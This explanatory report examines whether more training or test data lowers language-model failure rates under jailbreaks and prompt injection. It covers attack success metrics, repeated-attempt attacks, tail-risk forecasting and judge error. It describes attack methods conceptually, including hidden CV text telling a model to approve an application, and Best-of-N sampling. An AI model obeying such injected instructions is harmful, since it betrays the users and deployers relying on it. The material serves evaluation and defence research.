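# Does more data reduce the failure rate of language models under adversarial prompts?

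## Adversarial prompts, failure rates and the kinds of data that can be enlarged

A large language model is a program that continues a prompt by predicting one small piece of text (a token) after another. The result serves as an answer, a summary or a command to another program. Developers train these models to answer correctly and to refuse certain requests. An adversarial prompt is an input that a person has written, or a program has found by search, to make the model give a wrong answer or break its rules. The failure rate is the share of such prompts, or of attempts, on which the model does so.

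Language models fail on adversarial prompts more often than on ordinary ones. Larger data sets have fixed many of their other weaknesses, so more data is an obvious thing to try. "More data" can mean more training data, which can change the model, or more test data, which changes only what people know about the model. A model that fails on 12% of all attacks of a given type has that failure rate whether testers try fifty attacks or fifty thousand, though the larger sample gives a more precise estimate.

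### What the attacks look like

The mildest adversarial prompts only cause wrong answers. *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning* (Liu, Schwartz and Smith, 2019) reproduces an example from a reading test that Robin Jia and Percy Liang built in 2017. A passage states that John Elway led the Broncos to victory in Super Bowl XXXIII at the age of 38, and the question asks which quarterback was 38 in that game. Jia and Liang's method adds a sentence at the end about a quarterback called Jeff Dean, who had jersey number 37 in "Champ Bowl XXXIV". The added sentence does not contradict the right answer and should not mislead a person, but a model that relies on matching words may well answer "Jeff Dean".

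A jailbreak is an adversarial prompt from the user that gets a model to do what its developers trained it to refuse. Suppose a cinema chain trains its chatbot never to give away the ending of a film. A customer asks for an ending and is refused, then asks again as part of a game and gets the ending. *SoK* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) formally defines a jailbreak as an attack that starts from a request the model refuses and transforms it into a new prompt. The attack succeeds if the answer to the new prompt fulfils the original request.

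A prompt injection is an instruction that an attacker places in the input to override the instructions of someone with more authority, such as the company that built the application. Attackers often hide it in a document or in the output of a tool. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score CVs. One candidate adds hidden text telling the model to approve the application, and the model treats that text as an instruction. The user is the victim here, whereas in a jailbreak the user is the attacker. The categories overlap, however. NIST (2025), the American standards institute, also counts it as prompt injection when users type text that overrides the developer's instructions.

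### Failures per prompt and failures per goal

The simplest way to measure a failure rate is to collect one answer per prompt and count the failures. If a model fails on 30 of 200 adversarial prompts, its failure rate is 15%. Papers on attacks call the same quantity the attack success rate. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues that this name is misleading, because papers usually compute the share of *goals* that the attacker reaches. A goal is one thing the attacker wants, such as the ending of a particular film, and the attacker may make many attempts to get it.

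Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, accordingly give the rate for up to K attempts as the share of goals on which at least one attempt succeeds. If the attempts at a goal are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^K

With p = 1%, that comes to 1% for one attempt, about 60% for 90 attempts and 98% for 392 attempts, even though the model stays the same.

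The formula describes one goal. Across many goals, the failure rate under repeated attempts depends heavily on how the failures are spread. Two models could both fail on 2% of single attempts, and a test with one attempt per goal would rate them equally robust. If every goal has the same 2% chance of success on the first model, 90 attempts at each goal raise its failure rate to about 84%. If 2% of the goals succeed every time on the second model and the rest never do, its failure rate is still 2% after 90 attempts.

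The attack budget is the number of attempts, or the amount of computing, that an attacker may use on one goal. A failure rate means little unless the budget is also reported. Nguyen and colleagues point out that two attacks with the same number of attempts can use very different amounts of computing because of auxiliary models, gradient calculations and long answers.

When a task has a right answer, a model that gets an item wrong without any attack has shown a lack of ability rather than a lack of robustness. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2025) therefore counts only the items that the model classified correctly before the attack and, for harmful requests, only those that it had refused.

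Finally, a failure rate should be reported with an over-refusal rate, which measures how often the model refuses harmless requests. For example, a model might respond to a question about how to kill a stuck process on a computer with a warning about violence. Over-refusal is the usual side effect of safety training, and a model that refuses everything has a jailbreak failure rate of zero but is useless. If over-refusal rises while the failure rate falls, the model may have become more reluctant in general.

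### Fixed and adaptive attacks

A fixed attack set is a collection of adversarial prompts that was created before the model or defence being tested and is not changed afterwards. Fixed sets need few resources to run and test every model or defence on the same prompts. However, they measure whether a defence recognises known attacks, not whether it holds once an attacker rewords them, as *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) explains for injections.

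In an adaptive attack, the attacker tailors attempts to a particular model or defence, using each response to revise the next attempt. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) uses adaptive attacks in which the attacker knows the defence, and identifies the one defence for which the available resources did not allow an adaptive attack. The same model can have a low failure rate on a fixed set of prompts and a high one under adaptive attack, so a claim that more data lowered the failure rate is incomplete unless it specifies the kind of attack.

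### Five kinds of data

Five different things can grow when somebody enlarges the data.

- The test set. Testers run a finished model on more adversarial prompts. The model learns nothing from them.
- The pretraining text. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model picks up general patterns from vast amounts of unlabelled text, much of it from the internet. Developers do not collect this text with attacks in mind.
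- Examples of known attacks. After pretraining, developers adapt the model on a smaller and more selective set of examples, a step called fine-tuning. They can include attacks that other people have already documented, each paired with the behaviour they want in response. Training on such pairs is adversarial training.
- New attacks made against the current model. Developers attack the model they have, train it on the results, attack the retrained model, and so on in rounds, as Howe and colleagues do. The data set gets bigger here too, but its contents also follow the weaknesses that remain.
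- Training data for evaluators, which are models that score or screen the inputs or outputs of other models.

Evaluators have three different uses. One is as a guard classifier, which blocks harmful prompts before they reach the model or harmful answers before they reach the user. A guard classifier can fail to block an attack, and it can also block something harmless, which is its equivalent of over-refusal.

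A reward model learns from pairs of answers in which people have marked the one they prefer, and it then scores new answers. Developers use the scores to train the main model further or to choose among several outputs. In the training pipeline that NIST reproduces, the reward model comes after fine-tuning and before the last stage, reinforcement learning, in which the main model learns to produce answers that score well. The main model can therefore learn to give bad answers if the reward model scores them wrongly.

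A judge is a language model used to assess whether an answer is correct, harmful or better than another. Judges often determine which attacks count as successes, which complicates the division between training data and test data. If a research group retrains its judge on more examples, a chatbot's reported failure rate can change even though the chatbot has not.

### The learning curve

The standard way to describe the effect of training data is a learning curve, which plots error on new cases against the number of training examples, n. One training set can be lucky or unlucky, so Viering and Loog (2021), in *The Shape of Learning Curves*, define the curve as the average error over all the training sets of size n that one might have drawn. For failure rates, a common form of the curve is

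E(n) = F + A·n^(−a)

E(n) is the failure rate after training on n examples. F is the floor, which the failure rate approaches but never goes below, however much data of the same kind developers add. A sets the size of the part that more data can remove, and the exponent a sets how fast that part shrinks as n grows.

Suppose, for illustration, that F is 5%, A is 100% and a is 0.5. The failure rate is then 15% after 100 examples, 10% after 400, 6% after 10,000 and 5.1% after a million. Halving the part of the failure rate above the floor, F, always takes 2^(1/a) times as much data, which is four times as much when a is 0.5 and 1,024 times as much when a is 0.1.

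Novikov (2026), in *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems*, separates the error that comes from incomplete experience, which shrinks as the sample grows, from the error that comes from the limits of the available class of models, which does not shrink and so creates a floor. *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017) adds two more sources of the floor, the randomness of the task itself and mislabelled examples. The formula is a useful description, but Viering and Loog found learning curves so diverse that no single formula fits them all.

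While n is small and the curve is far above its floor, each batch of examples brings a visible improvement. A plateau is harder to interpret. The curve may have reached its floor, or the exponent may be so small that a real decline looks flat. Only a fit over a wide range of n can distinguish the two. Novikov also describes curves that level off for a while and then drop again.

The attack budget can also produce a plateau. Suppose training cuts the success rate of a single attempt from 50% to 10% on every goal. With 90 independent attempts per goal, the failure rate stays above 99.9% throughout, so a graph of it would not show the fivefold improvement.

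On some curves, failures increase with the amount of data. The formula cannot produce a rising curve if A and a are positive. In Novikov's model, a learner that never forgets cannot get worse under constant conditions, so a rising curve requires either forgetting or a change in the situations the learner meets. *A Survey of Learning Curves with Bad Behavior* (2022) notes that many practitioners dismiss such curves as artificial, but says nobody has shown that they don't occur in real applications.

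More pretraining data could plausibly raise the failure rate under adversarial prompts. NIST describes attacks that use inputs outside a model's safety training but within the range the model can interpret. If more pretraining text widens that range while the safety training stays the same, more inputs become available for such attacks.

### Structural flaws, scarce data and missing coverage

The right response to a plateau depends on its cause, which can't be determined from the plateau alone. Liu and colleagues distinguished two explanations for a model's failure on a specially built test set. The original training data may not have adequately covered the phenomenon being tested, or the model family may be unable to handle it. They add that both can be true.

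In this report, a data-scarcity artefact is a failure that disappears once developers supply enough examples of the missing kind. A structural flaw is a failure that examples alone do not remove, because its cause lies in the model, its training objective or its interface.

Prompt injection is the clearest candidate for a structural flaw in the interface. A database can keep commands and data apart, but David C argues that a language model has no such boundary, because it receives the developer's instructions and the data, such as a job applicant's CV, as one run of text from which it predicts the next token. Training can teach the model to give the instructions more weight, but the underlying mechanism still does not separate them from the data. He thinks such attacks may never be fully preventable and recommends limiting the damage they can do.

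The training objective can also be flawed. NIST uses the term "competing objectives" for cases where an attack sets a model's trained tendency to follow the user's instructions against its safety goals. More examples may shift the balance between the two, but the conflict remains as long as developers want both.

There is a third possibility, which people easily mistake for a structural flaw. Coverage is the number of distinct kinds of attack in a data set, as opposed to the number of examples. When coverage is missing, more of the same examples do nothing, but new kinds help. Novikov's model shows why. Let attacks come in kinds, where kind k makes up a share p_k of what the model meets in use and a share q_k of its training data, and let one example of a kind be enough to learn it. After n training examples the expected failure rate is

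Σ p_k · (1 − q_k)^n

A kind that never occurs in training has q_k = 0, so its term stays at p_k. If ten kinds are equally common in use and the training set contains only eight of them, the failure rate falls to 20% and stays there however many more examples of those eight it gains. Adding one example of each missing kind would reduce the failure rate to almost zero. On a graph, the 20% plateau looks the same as a floor caused by a structural flaw.

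The same sum also suggests a possible source of the power law in the learning curve. Suppose training and use have the same mix of kinds. If all kinds are equally common, the failure rate falls exponentially as data is added. If a few kinds are common and the others form a long tail of rare ones, it falls as a power law, because each further improvement requires examples of rarer kinds.

The most important of the model's many simplifications is its assumption that learning one kind of attack never helps with another, a limitation that Novikov acknowledges. Real language models generalise to some extent, and where one "kind" of attack ends and the next begins depends on how far they generalise.

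The shares p_k can also change when somebody chooses the attacks. In the example with ten kinds, an adaptive attacker who discovers one of the two missing kinds will use nothing else, which raises the failure rate from 20% to 100%. Novikov proves that with few training examples, the best plan in his model is to leave the rarest situations out of training. That is sound advice when situations arise by chance, but it leaves gaps that an adaptive attacker will search for.

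## What a larger test set does to the measured failure rate

Suppose a developer tries 100 adversarial prompts on a chatbot, and it fails on 10. The developer then draws 900 more prompts at random from the same source, and the chatbot fails on 90. The measured failure rate is still 10%, as expected, since random batches from the same source are equally hard on average. The extra prompts only make the measured rate likely to be closer to the true one.

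*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the questions in a test as a random draw from a very large, unseen population of questions. The true failure rate is then the average over that whole population, not only the 1,000 prompts tested.

### Sampling error

If the true rate is p and the testers draw n prompts independently, the standard error of the measured rate is

√(p(1 − p)/n)

The standard error is roughly how far the measured failure rate typically lies from the true one. If the true rate is 10%, the standard error is 3 percentage points for 100 prompts, 0.95 points for 1,000 and 0.3 points for 10,000. Halving it takes four times as many prompts.

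The textbook 95% interval is the measured rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) found in simulations that this interval is too narrow for small tests. With 100 questions, it contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. One alternative the paper recommends is the Wilson interval, which contains every candidate rate within 1.96 standard errors of the measured rate, with the standard error calculated from the candidate. The Wilson interval runs from about 5.5% to 17.4% for 10 failures in 100 prompts, and from about 8.3% to 12.0% for 100 failures in 1,000.

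After the first 100 prompts, the developer could still hope that the true rate was 6% and the batch was unlucky, but after 1,000 prompts that is no longer plausible. A rate that stays flat as the test set grows rules out a small-sample fluke, but it does not show a structural flaw. The rate would also stay flat if fifty training examples could fix the failure, because nobody trained the chatbot between the two tests. A larger test set also does not correct for a judge that mislabels answers or a fixed attack set that lacks newer attacks.

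The plus-or-minus formula doesn't work when the model never fails in the test. The measured rate is then zero, which makes the estimated standard error zero and shrinks the interval to a point. A better approach is to find the highest true rate that could plausibly have produced no failures. A model with failure rate p has no failures in n independent prompts with probability (1 − p)^n. Setting this probability to 5% and solving for p gives p ≈ 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. If a model has no failures in 300 prompts, its true rate could plausibly still be as high as about 1%.

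Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applied this reasoning to published safety tests. A clean result on AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful requests, still allows a failure rate of 0.57%, or about one in 174. Kaur also calculated how often a model with a given true rate would pass with no failures at all:

| True failure rate | 250 prompts | 520 prompts | 2,100 prompts | 10,000 prompts |
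|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8.1% | 0.5% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 77.9% | 59.4% | 12.2% | under 0.1% |
| 0.01% | 97.5% | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% |

A few hundred prompts are enough to rule out a failure rate of 1%, but a model with a rate of 0.01% will usually complete even the largest test that Kaur reviewed, which had 2,100 questions, without failing once. Comparing two models is harder. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between failure rates of 0.5% and 1%, testers need about 3,700 prompts for each model. With 520 prompts each, the chance is 23%.

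### Paraphrases and repeated answers

All these figures hold only if every prompt is an independent draw. Prompts in large attack sets often aren't independent, because the easy way to turn 20 requests into 1,000 prompts is to have a language model paraphrase each request 50 times. If a chatbot refuses one wording, it will probably refuse another, so the second wording adds less information than a new request would.

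Statisticians account for this with an effective sample size,

n / (1 + (m − 1)r)

Here m is the number of prompts in each group of paraphrases, and r is the correlation between outcomes within a group. The correlation is 0 when two wordings of one request are no more alike in their results than two unrelated prompts, and 1 when all the wordings of a request succeed or fail together. With 20 requests, 50 paraphrases of each and a correlation of 0.5, the 1,000 prompts give about as much precision as 1,000/25.5, or 39, independent ones. At a failure rate of 10%, the standard error is then 4.8 percentage points, compared with 0.95 for 1,000 independent prompts.

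Writing more paraphrases of the same requests barely increases the attack set's effective size. With 100 per request, the set has 2,000 prompts and an effective size of 39.6, and no number of paraphrases can raise that above 40. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) derives the same ceiling for a model that rates one item repeatedly, where the ratings are equivalent to at most 1/r independent ones. On one benchmark, ten ratings were equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ratings. Adding twenty new requests would double the effective size of the attack set.

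Measured correlations vary widely. In *Who Gets Named* (2026), models answered 120 prompts 20 times each, and a correlation of 0.26 made the 2,400 answers equivalent to 407 independent ones. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a test of advice on industrial maintenance, has about 45 variants of each underlying rule. The correlation was about 0.9, so the benchmark was equivalent to only about 130 independent questions, and the margin of error on a model's score widened from 1.2 to 7.5 points. Neither test uses adversarial prompts, so anyone who builds an attack set from paraphrases has to measure the correlation on that set.

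Sampling several answers to each prompt has a similar limit. Miller splits the variance of a test score into a part from the choice of questions and a part from the randomness of the answers. More answers per question reduce only the second part. In an example where question difficulty is spread evenly, two answers per question reduce the total variance by a third compared with one answer, four reduce it by half, and no number of answers can reduce it by more than two thirds.

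Kaur shows why the unit of counting matters using the model card for Claude 2, a chatbot that Anthropic released in 2023. The card reported that 4 of 328 test prompts had produced an answer judged more harmful than a standard refusal. Counting by prompt gives a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the failure rate. But Anthropic had sampled five answers per prompt, 1,640 in total, and did not report how many of them were harmful, so the failure rate per answer, which is closer to what users experience, cannot be calculated. Kaur also warns against entering an effective sample size into an exact interval formula, which requires a whole number of independent trials, and recommends a statistical model that includes the correlation directly.

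### What grows with the number of queries

Testing more queries does not tend to raise the average failure rate, but it does tend to make the worst observed case more severe. The most dangerous of 100,000 random queries is likely to be more dangerous than the most dangerous of 100, because there are more chances of drawing an extreme one.

The total number of failures grows too. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) considers a model that receives a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer. The model produces one harmful answer a day on average, and the chance of at least one on a given day is about 63%. A test with 1,000 such queries would almost certainly find none. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) argues more generally that, because public use is so heavy, behaviour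 too rare to appear during development will probably appear after release.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to predict the worst case from a small test. Their method relies on models generating answers partly at random, so a prompt that draws a refusal 999 times may draw a harmful answer the next time. They call the share of a prompt's answers that show the unwanted behaviour its elicitation probability. Even when a model passes a test of 1,000 prompts without a visible failure, researchers can use these probabilities to see how close it came to failing.

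The next step is to convert each elicitation probability p into a score,

−log(−log p)

With natural logarithms, a probability of 0.1% has a score of −1.93, 8% has a score of about −0.93 and 50% has a score of 0.37. The score rises with p and has no upper limit, so a trend in the scores always converts back to a probability below 1, however far it is extended.

Jones and colleagues then take the ten highest scores in the test. For each one they work out S, the share of prompts that score at least as high, and fit a straight line:

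log S = a · score + b

The slope a is negative because fewer prompts reach higher scores. The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima. For a wide range of distributions, the maximum of many draws approximately follows a Gumbel distribution, whose upper tail is a straight line on this kind of plot. The paper supports this choice with data and an analogy to the scaling laws of pretraining, but it does not prove that elicitation probabilities must follow this form.

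To forecast the worst of n queries, one extends the line to the point where S equals 1/n. The score there is −(log n + b)/a, and exp(−exp(−score)) converts it back into a probability. Suppose the fitted line gives a probability of 0.1% for the worst of 1,000 prompts, and the score rises by 0.5 for every tenfold increase in prompts. For 100,000 prompts, the score rises from −1.93 to −0.93, so the forecast for the worst prompt is about 8%. The average over all prompts, which is the ordinary failure rate for single answers, does not change.

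### How accurate the forecasts were

For the main experiment, a language model wrote 100,000 queries on each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. Jones and colleagues divided them into test sets of 100 to 1,000 queries and separate "deployment" sets of 10,000 to 90,000. They used each test set to forecast the highest elicitation probability in a deployment set and compared the forecast with the actual value. They did this for two Claude models and their base versions.

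The forecasts missed by 1.7 orders of magnitude on average, a factor of about 50. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten, missed by 2.4. About 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth, so the others must have missed by more than three orders of magnitude on average. Increasing the test set from 100 to 1,000 queries reduced the average error by about 0.7 orders of magnitude.

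An underestimate is the more dangerous error, because it makes a model look safer than it is. The line-fitting method underestimated the worst case 34% of the time and the bell curve 72% of the time. The methods differed much more when Jones and colleagues forecast how many queries would exceed a given elicitation probability. The line-fitting forecasts were off by 0.8 orders of magnitude and the bell-curve forecasts by 3.7, because a moderate error about the extreme queries becomes a huge error about how common they are.

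Estimating a tiny probability by sampling takes a very large number of answers, so for most of these results the researchers instead calculated the probability that the model would produce one particular harmful sentence, or a keyword within it. But a model can convey the same information in many other sentences, so they also ran a smaller, more realistic check on Claude 3.5 Haiku, in which they sampled answers and counted those that contained the keyword. They used 10,000 queries and sampled at least 100 answers to each query used for forecasting. The forecasts for the worst query were off by 0.17 orders of magnitude, compared with 0.47 when assuming that the worst query in deployment would be no worse than the worst one in the test. When no test query had reached an elicitation probability of 50% but a deployment query did, the method predicted this 75% of the time.

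The largest extrapolation was about three orders of magnitude, far less than the gap between a 1,000-query test and the billions of queries that popular models process. More importantly, test and deployment queries always came from the same source. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that real attackers may adjust their queries to the model, and a line fitted to one source of prompts may not hold for another. Each line is also fitted to ten points, so a few unusual queries can change its slope. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) applies the forecasting method outside language models and trains agents so that a small set of tasks better predicts their worst cases.

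### Estimating the tail directly

Angell and colleagues found a way to avoid the fixed sentence. They alter a model's internal activations to create an unsafe version that gives harmful answers more often, sample from that version, and then correct for the alteration. If the unsafe version is 1,000 times as likely as the original to produce a certain harmful answer, that answer counts for only a thousandth. The estimate from k sampled answers is

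(1/k) · Σ h(x) · P(x)/Q(x)

P(x) is the probability that the original model gives answer x, Q(x) is the probability that the unsafe version gives it, and h(x) is 1 if a judge labels the answer harmful and 0 otherwise. This technique, importance sampling, matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers. It requires access to the model's weights, so outsiders cannot use it on a closed model.

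The same study shows how many failures a test can miss when it collects only one answer per request. The researchers used 313 harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark, without any jailbreak. They first collected one answer to each, always choosing the most likely next token, and Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When they sampled 10,000 answers per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. Some of the increase could come from the judge's errors, because a judge that wrongly flags one in 10,000 harmless answers would flag about 63% of the requests even if every answer were harmless.

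The wording of a request also affects how often a model fails. Another model, Grok-3, wrote 25 ordinary paraphrases of each of 309 requests and refused to rewrite the other four. For one request, the estimated chance that the model Phi-4 would answer harmfully was about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the worst paraphrase. Paraphrases may therefore be useful for finding the worst case even if they are a poor way to narrow the error on an average.

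Angell and colleagues used these 7,725 paraphrases to test whether risks measured on some queries predict the worst case on others. They put a random 30% into an evaluation set and the remaining 70% into a deployment set. Let F(t) be the share of evaluation queries whose risk is at most t. The chance that at least one of n new queries exceeds t is then

1 − F(t)^n

The predictions were close to the results in the deployment set, but this test was easier than the one Jones and colleagues ran. The deployment set was only a little more than twice as large as the evaluation set. The formula also uses the observed shares directly, with no fitted tail, so it gives a probability of zero for any risk above the highest one in the evaluation set. The paper describes a random split of the queries and mentions no step to keep paraphrases of one request together. If the researchers assigned each paraphrase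 separately, nearly all the "unseen" queries were new wordings of requests already in the evaluation set.

### Repeated attempts on prompts of unequal difficulty

An attacker can also find rare failures by trying the same prompt repeatedly. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. For any single prompt, the chance that every attempt fails, (1 − p)^k, declines exponentially with k.

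When prompts differ in their chance of success, the share that the model still resists falls more slowly with repeated attempts, because the easy prompts succeed early and the hard ones remain. If every prompt has a 50% chance of success per attempt, the model still resists about 0.1% of them after 10 attempts. If the chances are instead spread evenly between 0 and 100%, the average is still 50%, but the model resists 1/(k + 1) of the prompts after k attempts, which is 9% after 10 attempts and 1% after 100.

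*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) uses this effect to explain why the success of repeated jailbreak attempts, averaged over a benchmark, had followed a power law in earlier experiments, even though the relationship for each prompt is exponential. Schaeffer and colleagues examined 159 prompts from the benchmark HarmBench and found exponential behaviour on each prompt and, for most models, a power law in the average. They proved that the average follows a power law with exponent b when the number of prompts with success probability near p is proportional to p^(b − 1) for very small p. The even spread above is the case b = 1. Llama 3 8B did not follow a power law, which fits the explanation, because every prompt succeeded within the permitted number of attempts and so there was no group of very hard prompts to slow the rise in average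 success.

The mathematics resembles that of Novikov's learning curves, in which many exponential declines combine into one power law because of a long tail of rare situations. It also suggests a better way to forecast the effect of many attack attempts. Schaeffer and colleagues estimate how single-attempt success probabilities are distributed across prompts, then calculate the average curve from that distribution instead of extending the observed curve. On synthetic data with a known answer, this reduced the error in the exponent about tenfold.

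Such a forecast depends on enough hard prompts in the test set. In *Escaping Alignment*, Biroli (2026) found that with a limited set (400 prompts in his main experiments), the hardest prompt eventually dominates the average and bends the curve away from the trend a larger set would show.

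## Measurement errors that a larger test set leaves in place

The calculations so far treat every recorded failure as real. In most jailbreak tests, a judge decides what counts as a failure, and its mistakes do not average out as the test grows. A judge that wrongly flags one in twenty harmless answers will do so at the same rate whether it grades a hundred answers or a hundred thousand.

### A floor made by the judge

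Let p be the true failure rate, s the share of true failures that the judge catches, and f its false-alarm rate, meaning the share of harmless answers that it flags as failures. The observed failure rate q is then

q = p·s + (1 − p)·f

Suppose s is 0.9 and f is 0.05. If the model fails on 2% of the prompts, the judge correctly flags a failure on 1.8% of all prompts and wrongly flags one on another 4.9%, so the observed failure rate is 6.7%. A model that never failed would still have an observed rate of 5%.

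This can make a learning curve look flat when it isn't. If training cuts the true rate from 20% to 2% and then to 0.2%, the observed rate goes from 22% to 6.7% to 5.2%, and the second tenfold improvement looks like the start of a plateau. Putting the learning curve F + A·n^(−a) in place of p gives an observed floor of

f + (s − f)·F

With this judge, the measured floor is 5% even if the real floor F is zero. More test prompts only make the estimate of this false floor more precise.

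A judge can also make a model look safer than it is. With the same s and f, the observed failure rate is too high for a model whose true rate is below one third and too low for a model whose true rate is above it, because missed failures then outnumber false alarms. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) derives this crossover point for imperfect judges in general.

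### Correcting for the judge

Solving the formula for p gives the correction:

p = (q − f)/(s − f)

The correction changes an observed rate of 6.7% to (0.067 − 0.05)/0.85, or 2%. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) traces it to Rogan and Gladen, who published it in 1978 as a way to estimate how common a condition is from the results of an imperfect screening test.

To estimate s and f, people label a calibration set of answers that the judge has also labelled. The share of failures can differ between the calibration set and the test set, as long as the judge's error rates are the same in both. In simulations by Lee and colleagues with 1,000 test answers, ordinary 95% intervals around the uncorrected rate almost never contained the true value. Corrected intervals based on 200 human labels contained it about 95% of the time.

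The corrected rate has a standard error of approximately

√(q(1 − q)/n + (1 − p)²·f(1 − f)/m₀ + p²·s(1 − s)/m₁) / (s − f)

Here n is the number of test answers, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of human-labelled harmless answers and failures. A larger test set shrinks only the first term, so once n is very large, the remaining uncertainty depends entirely on the human labels.

That uncertainty can be large when failures are rare. Suppose people label 250 random answers from the model with the 2% failure rate and find 5 failures. Even with an unlimited test set, the corrected rate has a standard error of 1.6 percentage points. If the testers ignore the judge and report the share of failures among the 250, the standard error is 0.9 points, so using the judge makes the estimate less precise.

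Lee and colleagues calculated when a corrected judge beats human scoring for the same number of labels. If the judge is right 90% of the time on both failures and harmless answers, it helps only when the true failure rate is between about 17% and 83%. At 95% accuracy the range widens to 6–94%, and below about 85% the judge never helps. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on the easier AlpacaEval benchmark, but none of the seven judges they tested was accurate enough on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers.

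### When the correction breaks

The correction divides by s − f, so it magnifies any error in the estimated rates when the judge is poor. If f is one percentage point higher than the testers believe, the corrected failure rate is about one point too high when s − f is 0.85, and can be nearly ten points too high when s − f is 0.1. A small overestimate of f can give a negative failure rate, which testers then have to set to zero.

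A judge whose error rates differ between models causes a more serious problem. Suppose two models both fail 2% of the time, but the judge's false-alarm rate f is 5% on the first and 10% on the second, perhaps because the second often discusses a dangerous topic before declining to help. The observed failure rates are 6.7% and 11.6%. If testers measured f only on the first model, the corrected rates are 2% and 7.8%, and testers could mistake a difference in writing style for a fourfold difference in safety.

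Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a real case of this, though with exam-style biology questions rather than attacks. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. With Mistral Large as the judge, s − f was 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's, and Gemma scored 12.7 points lower than Qwen on the uncorrected labels. Correcting both scores with shared error rates increased the deficit to 33 points, with a 95% interval of 19 to 49. Using separate error rates for each model removed the false deficit, but the interval ran from −64 to +53 points, too wide to show which model was more accurate.

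Fiedler had more success with PPI++, which starts from the human-labelled answers of the model being tested and uses the judge only to adjust the estimate. The adjustment gets less weight as the judge gets worse. PPI++ put Gemma ahead by 14.9 points, but its interval of 6 to 24 still did not contain the true value. Fiedler recommends reporting s, f and s − f for each model with confidence intervals, and making weaker claims when s − f is small or differs between models.

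### How judges perform on the output of attacks

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) shows that judge accuracy changes with the attack, the model and the topic. The researchers took 100 harmful requests from HarmBench and ran five attack methods, including asking directly, against four open-weight models with between 1 and 32 billion parameters. A judge from the StrongREJECT project screened all the answers. People labelled only those it flagged as harmful, because labelling the many refusals would have used up the budget.

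That left 6,642 labelled answers. The researchers labelled 2,370 themselves and hired labellers for the other 4,272. An answer counted as harmful if it scored 3 (partial compliance) or higher on a scale from 1 to 5, even if the information in it was wrong. Of these apparent successes, 1,437 (21.6%) were harmful and 5,205 (78.4%) were harmless, and therefore false alarms. The paper swaps the two percentages.

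This does not mean that the screening judge's false-alarm rate was 78%, because that rate is the share of all harmless answers that the judge flags, and those include the refusals that nobody labelled. The judge in the earlier example flags only 5% of harmless answers, yet when the true failure rate is 2%, 27% of the answers it flags are real failures. A low share of real failures among flagged answers can come from a bad judge, rare failures, or both.

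The researchers then tested four other judges on 2,746 of the labelled answers, with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers for every combination of model and attack, so guessing would score 50%. The judge supplied with HarmBench scored 45% on Llama-3.1-8B's answers to direct requests and 58% on those of the 27-billion-parameter Gemma. Answers from smaller models were slightly harder to judge. Accuracy also varied between topics and between individual requests. Keeping only the 41 requests on which judges did best raised average accuracy from 57% or 53% (the paper gives both figures) to 70%.

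Changing the threshold for calling an answer harmful did not help much. The judge JailJudge scored a random harmful answer from Llama above a random harmless one only 48% to 64% of the time, depending on the attack. Majority voting doesn't fix the problem either, since the judges tend to make the same mistakes. When only one of three judges was right about an answer, the fourth was right at most 45% of the time.

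These scores are worse than the judges would get in normal use, because every harmless answer in the test had already fooled one judge and the obvious refusals had been removed. The design also does not measure how many harmful answers the screening judge missed. The paper corrects success rates by multiplying them by the share of flagged answers that were really harmful, which removes false alarms but assumes there were no misses. To measure both, people would also have to label a random sample of unflagged answers.

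False alarms still matter when comparing attacks. Best-of-N, an attack that makes up to 10,000 attempts per request and keeps the answer that looks most harmful, had the highest success rate in one of the paper's comparisons before the correction and the lowest after it. More attempts raise the observed failure rate both by giving the model more chances to produce a harmful answer and by giving the judge more chances to flag a harmless one. The second effect appeared in the test by Angell and colleagues, which used 10,000 answers per request.

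### Refusal phrases

The crudest judge searches an answer for a list of refusal phrases and counts the attack as a success if it finds none.

A refusal-phrase check can overstate how often a model fails. In October 2026 Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2-7B, a small model that Meta released in 2023, 100 times each and in their original wording. The model failed on 100% of the requests according to the refusal-phrase check, 80% according to a fine-tuned classifier, and 50% according to a stricter judge that scored how specific and convincing each answer was. One author read the answers informally and estimated about 42%. Some of the answers counted as failures were incoherent text that contained words from the request.

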